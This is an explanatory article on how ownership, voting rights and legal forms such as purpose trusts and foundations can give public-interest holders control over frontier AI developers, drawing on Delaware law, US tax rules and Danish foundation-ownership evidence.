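# Ownership and voting structures for holding equity in frontier AI developers

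## What a share confers, and what a public-interest owner needs from it

Ownership and voting structures for frontier AI developers are the legal arrangements that determine who holds shares in companies training AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability, and what those shares let the holder decide. At most companies, the shareholders are investors who want a return. Two leading developers work differently. A trust elects most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both designs rest on the hope that whoever chooses the directors will care about more than the share price.

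How reasonable that hope is depends on company law, which for these two companies is the law of Delaware, the US state where most big American corporations are chartered. A company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that sets the financial and voting rights of each kind of share. A share's voting rights need not match its financial rights.

### The rights in a share, and how they come apart

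A share's economic rights are its claim on dividends and on the proceeds if the company is sold or wound up. Its general vote covers matters that go to shareholders as a whole. A share can also carry the right to elect particular directors, a veto over specified acts, and some right to see the company's records. The charter divides shares into classes, and all shares in a class have the same rights. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter gives drafters wide latitude in setting those rights. A class may have full, limited or no voting rights, rank ahead of other classes for dividends, or convert into another class when a specified event happens. Its rights may even depend on a decision by an outside person or body, provided the charter spells out how.

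The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter gives each share one vote unless the charter says otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win the board seats. A holder with 51% of the votes can therefore fill every seat, leaving a holder with 49% with none. An owner who will never have a majority needs seats that only its own class of shares can fill, which the code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter allows. The charter can also give some directors more votes than others, so that a minority of directors holds a majority of the board's votes.

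The charter can give one class of shares a veto by requiring that class's consent for a particular act. The Delaware Code also gives a class its own vote on any charter amendment that would change its rights for the worse. Some rights can instead be set out in a separate contract, because the Code lets a company make contracts with its shareholders despite the general rule that the board is in charge.

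Newcomers tend to overrate a shareholder's right to information. A shareholder who wants to inspect records must make a sworn written demand, for a purpose reasonably related to its interest as a shareholder. With narrow exceptions, it can then see only the records listed in the Delaware Code: the charter and bylaws, board minutes, the papers that directors received in connection with their decisions, three years of financial statements and a few other items. A test report on whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid is on that list only if it went to the board. To get anything else, the shareholder must show a court a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. A director can inspect any corporate record for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and the company can refuse only if it proves that the purpose is improper.

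Companies have long separated voting power from economic rights for ordinary commercial reasons. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Colon v. Bumble, Inc* (2023), a ruling on the charter of a dating-app company, describes two common structures. In a dual-class company, the two classes of stock have equal economic rights but unequal votes. In an Up-C, which insiders use for tax reasons, the votes are equal but the economic rights differ. If a company also issues stock with no votes, the court observed, insiders can keep control however small their economic stake becomes. Founders usually use these structures for their own benefit, but a public-interest owner can use them too. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported from Anthropic's October 2026 filing that the company expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion at its stock-market listing. Buying a majority of ordinary one-vote shares at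 that price would cost about $750 billion. No charity has that much money, so a public-interest owner of a frontier developer must get its votes through the company's charter.

### From a vote to a model release

The board of a Delaware company, not its shareholders, manages the business or directs the people who do. The bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen. Shareholders therefore have only indirect control over a model. They choose the directors, the directors choose and supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive and senior staff decide what to train and release.

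The companies' own safety policies leave that last decision largely to management. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting development or deployment plans. The board and the trust receive the decision and the underlying report afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is similar. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

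Suppose a trust has the right to elect most of a developer's directors. On Monday, its trustees learn that the chief executive will release a model on Friday, and they think the model is dangerous. They cannot order the release stopped or order the directors to stop it, because directors must use their own judgment on behalf of the company. But they can call the directors to raise their concerns. If the directors agree, the board can meet at short notice and overrule the chief executive.

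If the directors disagree, the trustees have to replace them. Holders of a class that elects its own directors can normally remove those directors without giving a reason, but a shareholders' meeting needs at least 10 days' notice. If the charter permits, a trust that holds every share of its class may be able to act by written consent instead of holding a meeting. It must still find willing successors, and this and the remaining steps would take until long after Friday. The new directors must study the issue, assemble a quorum, win a board vote, and then get the chief executive to comply or find a new one. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* draws a related conclusion from Anthropic's prospectus, that the trust elects and removes directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

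A power to stop a release skips all of this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a new AI system that it finds dangerous, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. The body with the power needs only to know about the release and make one decision. Delaware law leaves room for such a power in a company's charter. The rule that the board manages the company applies "except as may be otherwise provided" in the charter, which may give particular board powers to someone else.

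The stopping power has drawbacks compared with electing directors, because it covers only the matters its drafter thought of and can only block decisions. It cannot raise the budget for safety research or pick a more careful chief executive. Electing directors can influence all of those things in time. It may have some effect even if the votes are never used, since a chief executive who knows who chooses the board has a reason to avoid a fight with them. But it influences a company's conduct over the next year or two, which is too slow when a released model can do its damage in a week.

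### External harm, and votes without profits

A public-interest owner would want any of these powers because of external harm, meaning losses the firm causes to people who are neither its owners nor its staff. Suppose a developer releases a model that will earn it $100 million, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, costing the hospital and its patients $300 million. Society as a whole loses $200 million, but a shareholder with 1% of the developer gains $1 million unless a court makes the company pay.

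Courts and regulators sometimes make a company, and therefore its owners, pay for harm to outsiders, which gives even a selfish owner some reason to take care. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of pushing back against shareholder activists who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But the payment came late, and shareholders who saw the problem early lacked the votes to do anything about it. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so in a catastrophe on the scale that some AI developers themselves warn of, most of the loss would stay with the victims.

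An owner who wants to limit external harm therefore has a reason to take votes and refuse profits. If it held economic rights, it would lose money for every month a profitable model was delayed, and this would bias its judgment about whether to delay. Investors can keep nearly all of the financial return, so the company can still raise capital. Anthropic's trust follows this pattern. Its outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described the financial claim of its shares as very small in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and the prospectus later put it at nothing.

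A holder with no financial stake in the company's success loses nothing if it fails, and might block useful products out of excessive caution or inattention. Investors will want protection against that. Morley and colleagues describe one such protection at Anthropic, where a large enough majority of shareholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but that power also weakens the trust. A holder without dividends also needs someone to pay for its staff and advisers, and if the company pays, the holder depends on the people it is supposed to watch.

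A holder's incentives also depend on its whole position, not just the special share. Anthropic's founders control a share with 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights, but each of the seven also owns more than 240 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They therefore have a financial interest that a trustee with no stake lacks. The OpenAI Foundation has power over the board and about a quarter of the equity. The equity pays for charitable work but also gives the foundation a large interest in the company's valuation.

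### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. Delaware created this form in August 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*). PBC status does much less than a public-interest owner would.

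The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. It does not rank or weight them. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested for this purpose. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of the rules on shielding directors from damages and covering their legal costs.

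Two public benefit corporation (PBC) boards could have the same evidence about the same risky model and decide differently. One releases it because it judges that the benefits to users and investors outweigh a modest danger. The other holds it back for six months and gives up a great deal of revenue. If both boards read and considered the evidence, both have very probably complied with their legal duties. PBC status helps the second board because its shareholders will find it hard to punish the delay, but the first board is equally protected. The law permits caution without requiring it, so it matters a great deal who picks the directors.

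The right to sue to enforce the balance is also limited to shareholders with a large enough holding. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company affects, so the hospital's patients cannot sue under them, though they may have claims under other laws. At an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, which for OpenAI was roughly $10 billion of stock at the $500 billion valuation The Philadelphia Inquirer gave in late 2025. At a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and many investors can meet it.

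Under the statute's wording, a trust whose only holding is one special share that never trades would probably fail both tests. It could elect the board yet lack standing to sue over the board's central duty. At a listed company, the trust could fix this cheaply by also owning $2 million of ordinary shares or by finding investors to join the suit. The suit might still fail, because the board is held to a lenient standard.

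The subchapter also requires the company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring progress towards them. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### Four questions for a designer

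Because PBC status leaves so much to the directors' discretion, the protection has to come from the shares and whoever holds them. Anyone designing or judging such an arrangement has four questions to answer, preferably in order.

The first question is who holds the share, because giving broad powers to a holder with the wrong incentives may be worse than giving it none. A trust, a foundation, a founders' company and a body of employees have different reasons to care about outsiders, and they can fail in different ways.

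A description of what a share confers should specify which board seats its holder can fill, whether the holder can remove the people in them, and whether it can stop a training run or a release directly or must go through the board and then management.

A right in the charter lasts only as long as the people who can amend the charter keep it. The class vote on harmful amendments gives some protection, but a power set out only in company policy has much less. At Anthropic, for example, the board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and only has to consult the trust.

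The holder also needs timely information. Under the default rules, a company has five business days to answer a shareholder's demand for records before the shareholder can go to court, and the company may have released a model by then. The holder therefore needs a right, in the charter or a contract, to notice before a release decision, and it needs the test results as well as the minutes. Anthropic's original design gave the trustees advance notice of certain key board actions and a broad right to request information, although the company could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. A release that the chief executive approves without a board decision might not trigger that notice.

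## Choosing a trust or a foundation as the holder

A holder that is meant to vote in the public's interest should have no owners who expect profits. Two legal forms meet this requirement, the purpose trust and the charitable foundation. In a purpose trust, such as the one Anthropic uses, trustees hold property to serve a stated purpose. A charitable foundation, such as the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit organisation with its own board and usually an endowment. Either can hold a share with the right to elect directors. They differ most in who can sue the people in charge and, in the United States, in how much of a company they may control.

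### Duties, courts and taxes

Creating a purpose trust takes a written agreement, willing trustees and some property, which can be a single share, but no government approval. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so English law strikes it down unless it is charitable, as ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* explains. Under Pennsylvania Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, a non-charitable purpose trust is valid but nobody can enforce it for more than 21 years. Delaware accepts a trust for any declared purpose that is not impossible to attain, and its purpose-trust statute sets no such time limit. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers, to make sure that Delaware law and courts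 would apply.

When a trust has no beneficiary to enforce it, Delaware law gives that role to an "enforcer". The trust document names this person, and the Court of Chancery appoints one if nobody named is willing and able to serve. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, in force since August 2025, sets out the role for both old and new trusts. By default, an enforcer is a fiduciary, who must put the trust's purpose ahead of personal interests. The parties can change the trust by agreement only if every serving enforcer consents or does not object, unless the trust document provides otherwise. The document can also make the enforcer the only person with standing to sue.

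A trust's designer should choose its enforcers as carefully as its trustees. At Anthropic, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Both have good reason to sue trustees who obstruct the business but little reason to sue trustees who are too lenient with it. A designer worried about lenient trustees should name at least one enforcer with no tie to the company or its investors, and fund that enforcer's legal costs.

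A foundation takes more paperwork to set up than a trust, since its founders usually have to incorporate a nonprofit under state law and apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for federal tax exemption. In return, it gets an enforcer the company did not pick, the state attorney general, who can sue a charity's managers on behalf of the public. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used this power as leverage over OpenAI in 2025. But an attorney general has thousands of charities to watch, and in many states is elected, so enforcement priorities may change at the next election.

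A foundation's directors must pursue its charitable purposes and cannot treat investors' returns as a goal in themselves, whereas a purpose trust can have a mixed purpose. Anthropic's trustees, for example, must see that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. This lets them compromise between the two, but it also makes it hard to show that they compromised too much. Drafters who want safety to come first should write that priority into the trust document.

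Tax matters less for the trust than for the foundation. A non-charitable purpose trust has no exemption and its donors get no charitable deduction, but shares that pay no dividends produce almost no income to tax. A foundation's donors can deduct their gifts and most of its income is exempt, but it faces special excise taxes. Civic Source's *Title 26, Chapter 42* lists them, including taxes on investment income, dealings with insiders and failure to distribute income. Another is a yearly 10% tax on investments that jeopardise the foundation's charitable purposes. A foundation that spent most of its endowment on shares in a single loss-making AI developer would have to take that tax seriously.

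### The limit on foundations' business holdings

The most important of these taxes makes it ruinously expensive for most private foundations to control a company. A private foundation is, roughly, a charity whose money comes from one donor, family or company instead of the wider public. Section 4943 of the *Internal Revenue Code* lets it own up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever is owned by its "disqualified persons", who are mainly its large donors, its managers and their families. If the founder who endowed the foundation still has 12% of the votes, the foundation can have up to 8%.

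Suppose a founder gives a foundation 60% of a developer worth $10 billion, with one vote per share, and no disqualified person holds any votes. The foundation has five years to sell down to 20%. The IRS can allow another five for an unusually large and complex gift if the foundation has tried hard to sell and submits a plan for doing so to both the IRS and the state attorney general. After that, the foundation owes a 10% tax on the excess 40%, which is worth $4 billion, or $400 million a year. If it still has the excess when the IRS formally demands or assesses the tax, it owes a further 200%, or $8 billion, which is more than the $6 billion its entire stake is worth.

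The outcome is less certain for a special share with votes but no economic rights. The limit counts voting stock, so a share that elects most of the board would probably exceed it. The tax is a percentage of value, so the bill might be small for a share that pays nothing. But the IRS could argue that control of a large company's board is very valuable, and a structure meant to last for decades should not depend on winning that argument.

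Most of the exceptions are of little use to a public-interest owner. The ceiling rises to 35% only if people unconnected with the foundation have effective control of the company. A foundation can always keep a stake of up to 2% of both votes and value. It can hold any amount of non-voting stock as long as its disqualified persons together have no more than 20% of the votes. A private foundation may therefore be entitled to most of a developer's profits but have no say over its models, which is nearly the reverse of what the owner described in the previous section needs. The limit also does not apply to a business "functionally related" to the foundation's charitable work, but the foundation would have to persuade the IRS that selling AI services is part of that work.

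In 2018, Congress added one exception that allows full control of a company whose owners donate it to charity. Adler & Colvin's *Excess Business Holdings and 4943g* describes the exception as narrow, and applying its conditions to a frontier AI developer shows why.

- The foundation must hold 100% of the voting stock throughout the year. No investor, founder or employee can keep a single vote.
- It must have acquired all of its interest other than by purchase. It could not buy new shares when the company needed money.
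- Within 120 days of each year's end, the company must pay the foundation an amount equal to its whole net operating income, less tax and a reasonable reserve for business needs. Outside investors could own non-voting shares, but there would be little left to pay them with.
- No major donor to the foundation, and no member of a donor's family, can be a director, officer, employee or contractor of the company. Founders who gave their shares away would have to leave the laboratory they built.
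- Most of the foundation's board must be people who are neither directors or officers of the company nor relatives of a major donor, and the company can have no loans outstanding to those donors or their families.

A developer that is still raising capital and whose founders run its research could not meet these conditions, though an established food or clothing company with a retiring owner could.

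The limit covers private foundations, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors advise on the grants) and certain organisations that support other charities, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4943*. It does not cover public charities, which have broad support, or non-charitable purpose trusts. Renaming a foundation a trust does not avoid the limit, because US law treats a wholly charitable trust much like a private foundation once its donors have taken tax deductions. A charity whose income comes almost entirely from one company's shares may also have trouble remaining a public charity. In the United States, a purpose trust is usually simpler for a holder that needs votes and no profits. A foundation makes more sense if the holder will also own a large part of the equity and spend the proceeds, provided it can stay outside the limit.

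### Appointing and equipping the people inside

A trust or a foundation is only as good as the people who run it. The company usually picks the first trustees, as Anthropic did, and someone else has to pick their successors. If the sitting trustees choose, neither management nor investors can fill the seats with allies. But trustees tend to recruit people like themselves, and Anthropic's must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. It would be a sign of trouble if several new trustees in a row came from the company's investors, suppliers and former staff, or if seats stayed empty for a year. Letting an outside body, such as a scientific academy, appoint one or two trustees would bring in outsiders, but it would do little good if the academy used the seat to honour a retiring member.

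Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers re-evaluate them often. This makes it easy to drop a trustee who has lost interest, but also one who has annoyed the others by starting a dispute with management. In a body of five, replacing two people can change the majority. Longer, staggered terms with removal only for misconduct protect both kinds of trustee. Several departures shortly after a dispute suggest pressure, and none for ten years suggests that nobody is checking whether trustees still take part.

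Funding is the easiest of these problems to solve when the trust is set up and among the hardest to solve later. An endowment would keep a trust that receives no dividends from depending on the company for annual funding. If the trust needs $5 million a year for trustees' pay, staff and advisers, and the endowment pays out 4% a year, it would need an endowment of $125 million. That is a lot for a charity but very little for a developer worth hundreds of billions. The endowment should not consist of the developer's own stock, because that would give the trust the financial interest that its special share was designed to exclude. If the company instead funds the trust year by year, a budget cut soon after a disagreement would be a warning sign that the company is using funding to pressure the trust.

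Trustees with other jobs cannot read several hundred pages of model tests in a week, so they need paid staff, some of whom can judge the tests for themselves. The main objections are that a permanent staff costs money and may find fault to look busy. Staff who are on loan from the developer, or who hope to work there next, are a worse problem because they will be reluctant to embarrass it. If the trustees have never asked for a test that management did not propose, their staff are probably just summarising what the company gives them.

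The trust should also have its own lawyers before its first dispute. Company counsel owe their duties to the company, and the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust were acting for Anthropic. That is normal when a company sets up a trust, but it means somebody else should read the documents on the trustees' behalf. A separate law firm may still not be independent if it hopes to win the developer's business. Signs of a problem are that the trustees take the company's word for what they are allowed to do, or wait weeks for an answer to an urgent question about their powers.

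The trustees' right to information needs deadlines and few exceptions. Companies have some reason to object that every additional reader adds to the risk of a leak, but confidentiality terms can deal with most of that risk. Exceptions for confidential or burdensome requests are a bigger problem, because management decides when they apply. The right has failed if trustees learn of a serious incident from the newspapers. A log of every request, with the date of the reply and the reason for any refusal, would let the trustees or an enforcer see whether the right is working.

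The information trustees receive also affects what they care about. Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* examined the distance between Danish foundation boards and the management of the companies their foundations own. An early version of the study used data on 121 companies from 2003 to 2008, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). Greater distance was associated with better economic performance. Hansmann and Thomsen propose that a distant board focuses on profitability because it receives information in roughly the form that outside investors would.

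This supports keeping company insiders off the holder's board. It also suggests that, at an AI developer, trustees who are independent of management may start to think like investors if they see mostly financial reports. Regular reports to them should cover dangerous capabilities, security breaches and near misses in at least as much detail as revenue.

### The Danish evidence

The best evidence on companies with owners of this kind comes from Denmark, where foundations have owned large businesses for a century. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* reports that Denmark has more than 1,300 of these "industrial" foundations, about 400 of them economically significant, and that they account for about 10% of private business. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, Thomsen (1996) examined the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992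 and found, to his surprise, that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. Conventional economics would predict poor results, since nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when the company does well.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned firms outside finance with about 50,000 other firms from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that a foundation-owned firm has a 30% chance of surviving past the age of 40, compared with 10% for other firms. The foundation-owned firms also relied less on debt. Equity financed 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at other firms, and the gap was about 11 percentage points after adjusting for size, profitability and industry. Managers left foundation-owned firms less often, after adjusting for the number of managers at each firm.

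The survival figures make foundation ownership look better than it is, as Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge. Founders typically hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, so firms that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The gap is still wide among firms that reached 30. By the age of 60, 80% of the ordinary firms were gone, against 30% of the foundation-owned ones. But founders presumably give away companies they expect to last, so the gap may reflect their good judgment rather than the effect of foundation ownership. Foundation-owned firms were also not statistically significantly less likely than family-owned firms to close or be taken over, so patient owners of several kinds may do equally well.

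A more recent study bears more directly on harm to outsiders. *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, an IE University article by one of the researchers, reports that among companies in 28 countries, foundation-owned ones scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings and remained financially competitive. This is encouraging, but such ratings depend heavily on the policies and data companies disclose, and a high score is weak evidence that a company would give up a profitable product because it is dangerous.

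The meaning of "foundation-owned" varies too. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* summarises a talk by Thomsen that covered 237 firms worldwide. A firm counted as foundation-owned if a foundation was its largest owner and held at least 10% of the votes. A foundation with 10% may have influence but often lacks control. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022), in *Enterprise Foundations*, describe the whole literature as limited but growing.

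### Novo Nordisk and Patagonia

The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk is the clearest recent example of a foundation using voting control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which dates from 1924, holds its stake through a subsidiary, Novo Holdings. According to Novo Nordisk, the subsidiary had 28.05% of the company's capital and 77.28% of its votes in November 2024. The foundation's objectives are to give the group's companies a stable basis for their business and research, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

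In 2025, Novo Nordisk's shares slumped as it fell behind its American rival Eli Lilly, and the chief executive lost his job. On the day the company announced his departure, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the company's board as an observer, and shareholders were due to vote on electing him at the 2026 annual meeting (Novo Nordisk Foundation, *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*). The foundation then sought a much broader change to the board, while the board proposed to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides could not agree and, citing the foundation's majority of the votes, called a special meeting of shareholders. The chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors said they would not stand. Fortune (2025) described the outcome as a victory for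 the foundation in its drive for immediate, sweeping changes to support the new chief executive's strategy.

On 14 November, Novo Nordisk's shareholders elected Sørensen as chair. He also chaired the foundation, according to BioSpace. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, but Novo Holdings planned to make another of Novo Nordisk's new directors its vice chair. These arrangements left little of the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen associate with good results.

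The episode shows that a charity's board can be willing to use its votes against a company's directors. This one replaced seven of them, with 24 days between announcement and election. That is quick for a large listed company but far too slow to stop a model release that is only days away. The foundation was also acting to rescue a business in commercial trouble. Thomsen and colleagues found the same tendency in their sample, where a loss led to more departures of managers at foundation-owned firms than at others. An AI developer's foundation would instead have to decide whether to intervene when the business is doing very well and the danger is to other people.

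The outdoor-clothing company Patagonia has a purpose trust that holds nearly all of the control and receives very little of the money. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family moved all of the voting stock, about 2% of the equity, into the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the other 98%, which has no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that works on environmental causes. The trust controls who sits on the board, and Holdfast receives most of the dividends. If the family had given the whole company to a private foundation under the 2018 exception, they could not have kept jobs or board seats at Patagonia.

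The people who built Patagonia have been closely involved in the trust, so its first few years are a poor guide to how it will act once others run it. The company also had no outside investors when the family made the change. If the trustees decide to sell fewer jackets to protect the environment, Holdfast receives less money, but no lender or shareholder can demand more growth as a condition of further funding.

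Most of the successful Danish companies were mature, profitable and able to pay for much of their own growth when their founders gave them away. Thomsen and colleagues argue that foundation ownership needs this kind of cash flow, because a foundation that refuses to dilute its votes limits how much capital the company can raise from others. A frontier AI developer raises enormous sums from outsiders years before it could finance itself, and each investor can ask for a weaker trust or foundation as a condition of investing. The Danish figures come from companies that seldom had to accept a weaker holder in exchange for capital, so they provide little evidence of how a trust or foundation would fare under that pressure.

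## Writing the voting rights

When a developer issues new shares to raise money, a trust or foundation that buys none of them can lose voting power, depending on how the charter defines its votes. Drafters can define those votes in several ways.

### Board seats, extra votes and shares without votes

A class of stock that elects a set number of directors is the most direct protection against dilution. New shares in other classes do not weaken it, because their holders cannot vote on its seats. The leading case on such shares, the Delaware Supreme Court's *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), concerned Giant Food, a supermarket company that two families controlled equally, each electing two of the four directors. In 1949, to prevent deadlocks, they added a fifth seat, to be filled by the holder of a single new share with a face value of $10. The share paid no dividends, and its holder would get back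 only the $10 if the company closed.

The share went to the company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, who elected himself to the seat. In 1964, the board made him president by three votes to two, and he used his share to help approve a 15-year employment contract for himself. The head of the losing family sued. The court upheld the share, because Delaware law allows stock with only voting rights, just as it allows stock with only property rights. The court did not rule on whether Danzansky had misused his position.

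Giant Food's prospectuses told investors that the share existed only to prevent deadlocks, but the charter did not limit it to that use. If trustees are not meant to take paid jobs at the company they oversee, the charter or the trust document should forbid it. The Giant Food charter also let four of the five directors buy the share back for $10. A trust should not accept such a clause unless the buy-back requires its consent. The charter should also fix the size of the board or define the trust's seats as a majority of it. Otherwise, the company could expand a board of five to nine, and a trust that filled three seats would lose its majority.

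Shares that carry only the right to elect directors give their owner no vote on a merger or most other matters that go to shareholders. An owner that wants to vote on those matters needs general voting rights as well.

Founders usually get their voting power from shares with several votes each. Renaissance Capital, which tracks stock-market listings, gives ten to one as the usual ratio and 20 to one as a more extreme case. The energy company TerraForm Global gave insiders 100 votes per share in 2015. At ten to one, insiders have a majority of the votes once they own more than about 9.1% of the shares. The rocket company SpaceX used this ratio when it went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Elon Musk has about 42% of the economic rights and more than 80% of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

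The extra votes can depend on who owns the share. In the Bumble case, the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld a charter that gives a share ten votes if the founder or the investment firm Blackstone owns it and one vote if anyone else does. A developer could use similar wording to give a trust ten votes for every share it owns. A charter can also give large holders fewer votes per share. Lexplug's *Providence & Worcester Co. v. Baker* summarises a case in which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld such a rule. A developer could use one to keep any single investor from buying a controlling block.

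None of this fully protects against dilution. Suppose a trust's share has 11 billion votes and all other shares together have 10 billion, so the trust has 52.4% of the vote. If the company issues 2 billion more one-vote shares, the trust's portion falls to 47.8% and it loses its majority.

The company could avoid this by issuing shares without votes. Snap, the social media company, sold such shares to the public in 2017 and drew heavy criticism. Anthropic has issued them mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But non-voting shares may later gain votes, as Anthropic's do when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If a founder has 5.1 billion of a company's 10 billion votes and 2 billion non-voting shares gain one vote each, the founder's part of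 the vote drops from 51% to 42.5%. A drafter should therefore count convertible shares as if they already had votes.

### The fixed-percentage share

A fixed-percentage share has no set number of votes. The charter contains a formula that recalculates the number so that the share always has the same part of the general vote. If all other voting shares together have V votes, a 50.1% share has

(0.501 / 0.499) × V votes.

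A single share can be written to always carry 50.1% of the total vote. If all other shares carry 10 billion votes, it carries about 10.04 billion. If the company then issues 2 billion more one-vote shares, it carries about 12.05 billion. Anthropic's founders control a share like this, and according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the charter resets its number of votes on the date chosen for each shareholder vote.

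The drafter has to specify which votes the percentage is based on. Suppose the formula gives the special share 50.1% by counting all 10 billion of the other votes, but the holders of only 8 billion take part. The special share still casts 10.04 billion votes, which is about 56% of the votes cast. A formula that counts only the votes present would keep it at 50.1%.

A holder with 50.1% of the votes decides any ordinary vote alone. If a proposal requires two-thirds of all votes, the holder also needs about a third of the other votes. The holder has no control over a vote that the law or the charter reserves to another class of shares.

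Founders who plan to give away most of their wealth have a particular reason to want such a share. The example below is simplified, but its share numbers are close to Anthropic's. The founders own 1.7 billion of a company's 17 billion shares. Their shares have ten votes each, and all the others have one. They give 80% of their shares to charity, and each donated share then has only one vote.

| | Before the gift | After the gift |
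|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares | 1.7 billion | 0.34 billion |
| Founders' votes | 17 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Everyone else's votes | 15.3 billion | 16.66 billion |
| Founders' part of the vote | 52.6% | about 17% |

The founders would lose their majority after giving away only about 9% of their shares. With 100 votes per share, they would still have about 67% of the vote after the whole gift, but they would start with almost 92%, far more than they need for control. With a fixed-percentage share, they would have 50.1% of the vote both before and after the gift.

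Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so this is a practical question for them. The share removes a selfish reason for breaking the pledge, but it could also let people with 2% of the economic rights outvote the owners of the other 98%.

### Vetoes and pooled votes

A golden share has little or no economic value, but its holder can block or decide matters listed in the charter. Governments are the best-known holders, though a trust or foundation can hold one too. Unlike a majority of the general vote, a golden share can cover decisions that would never otherwise go to shareholders, such as releasing a model. In *Lehrman*, the court contrasted Giant Food's charter with a private agreement from an earlier case, in which some shareholders had tried to move directors' decisions to an arbitrator. Delaware has since made such contracts easier, but putting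 a veto in the charter is still safer.

The hardest part of drafting a golden share is listing the matters it covers. If the veto applies to "the release of a new model", management can avoid it by calling the model an update or offering it only to selected customers. A better definition is giving anyone outside the company access to a system that has not passed a named test. The list also needs a deadline for the holder's answer, because a company left waiting for months will look for a way around the veto.

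A share's rights can depend on an outside body's decision, so a trust could hold a veto that takes effect only when a named testing institute finds a dangerous capability in a model. Investors might accept this more readily than a permanent veto. But the veto would not take effect in time if the institute tested too slowly or the developer refused it access.

Shareholders can also pool their existing votes through a voting agreement, in which they promise to vote the same way or as a majority of them decides. This is cheap to set up and needs no change to the charter, but it covers only the signatories' shares. If a signatory sells shares, the votes attached to them generally leave the pool.

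A proxy authorises someone else to cast a shareholder's votes. Under the Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations*, a proxy is irrevocable only if it says so and the person receiving it has a legally sufficient interest in the stock or the company. A lender who has taken the shares as security would normally have such an interest, but a charity that merely offers to vote employees' shares responsibly may not. If it doesn't, the employees could withdraw their proxies during a dispute with management, when the charity would most need them.

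A voting trust is harder to leave. The Delaware Code's *Voting trusts and other voting agreements* (2021) lets shareholders transfer their stock to a trustee, who votes it for as long as their written agreement provides. The shareholders can keep the economic rights. When the court decided *Lehrman*, the law limited voting trusts to ten years, and the plaintiff argued that the $10 share was a voting trust in disguise and therefore unlawful. The court disagreed because the families still voted all of their own stock, even though the new share had diluted it. The distinction matters less now that the ten-year limit is gone, but a practical difference remains, because a new class of stock can create votes while a voting trust has only the votes that shareholders deposit.

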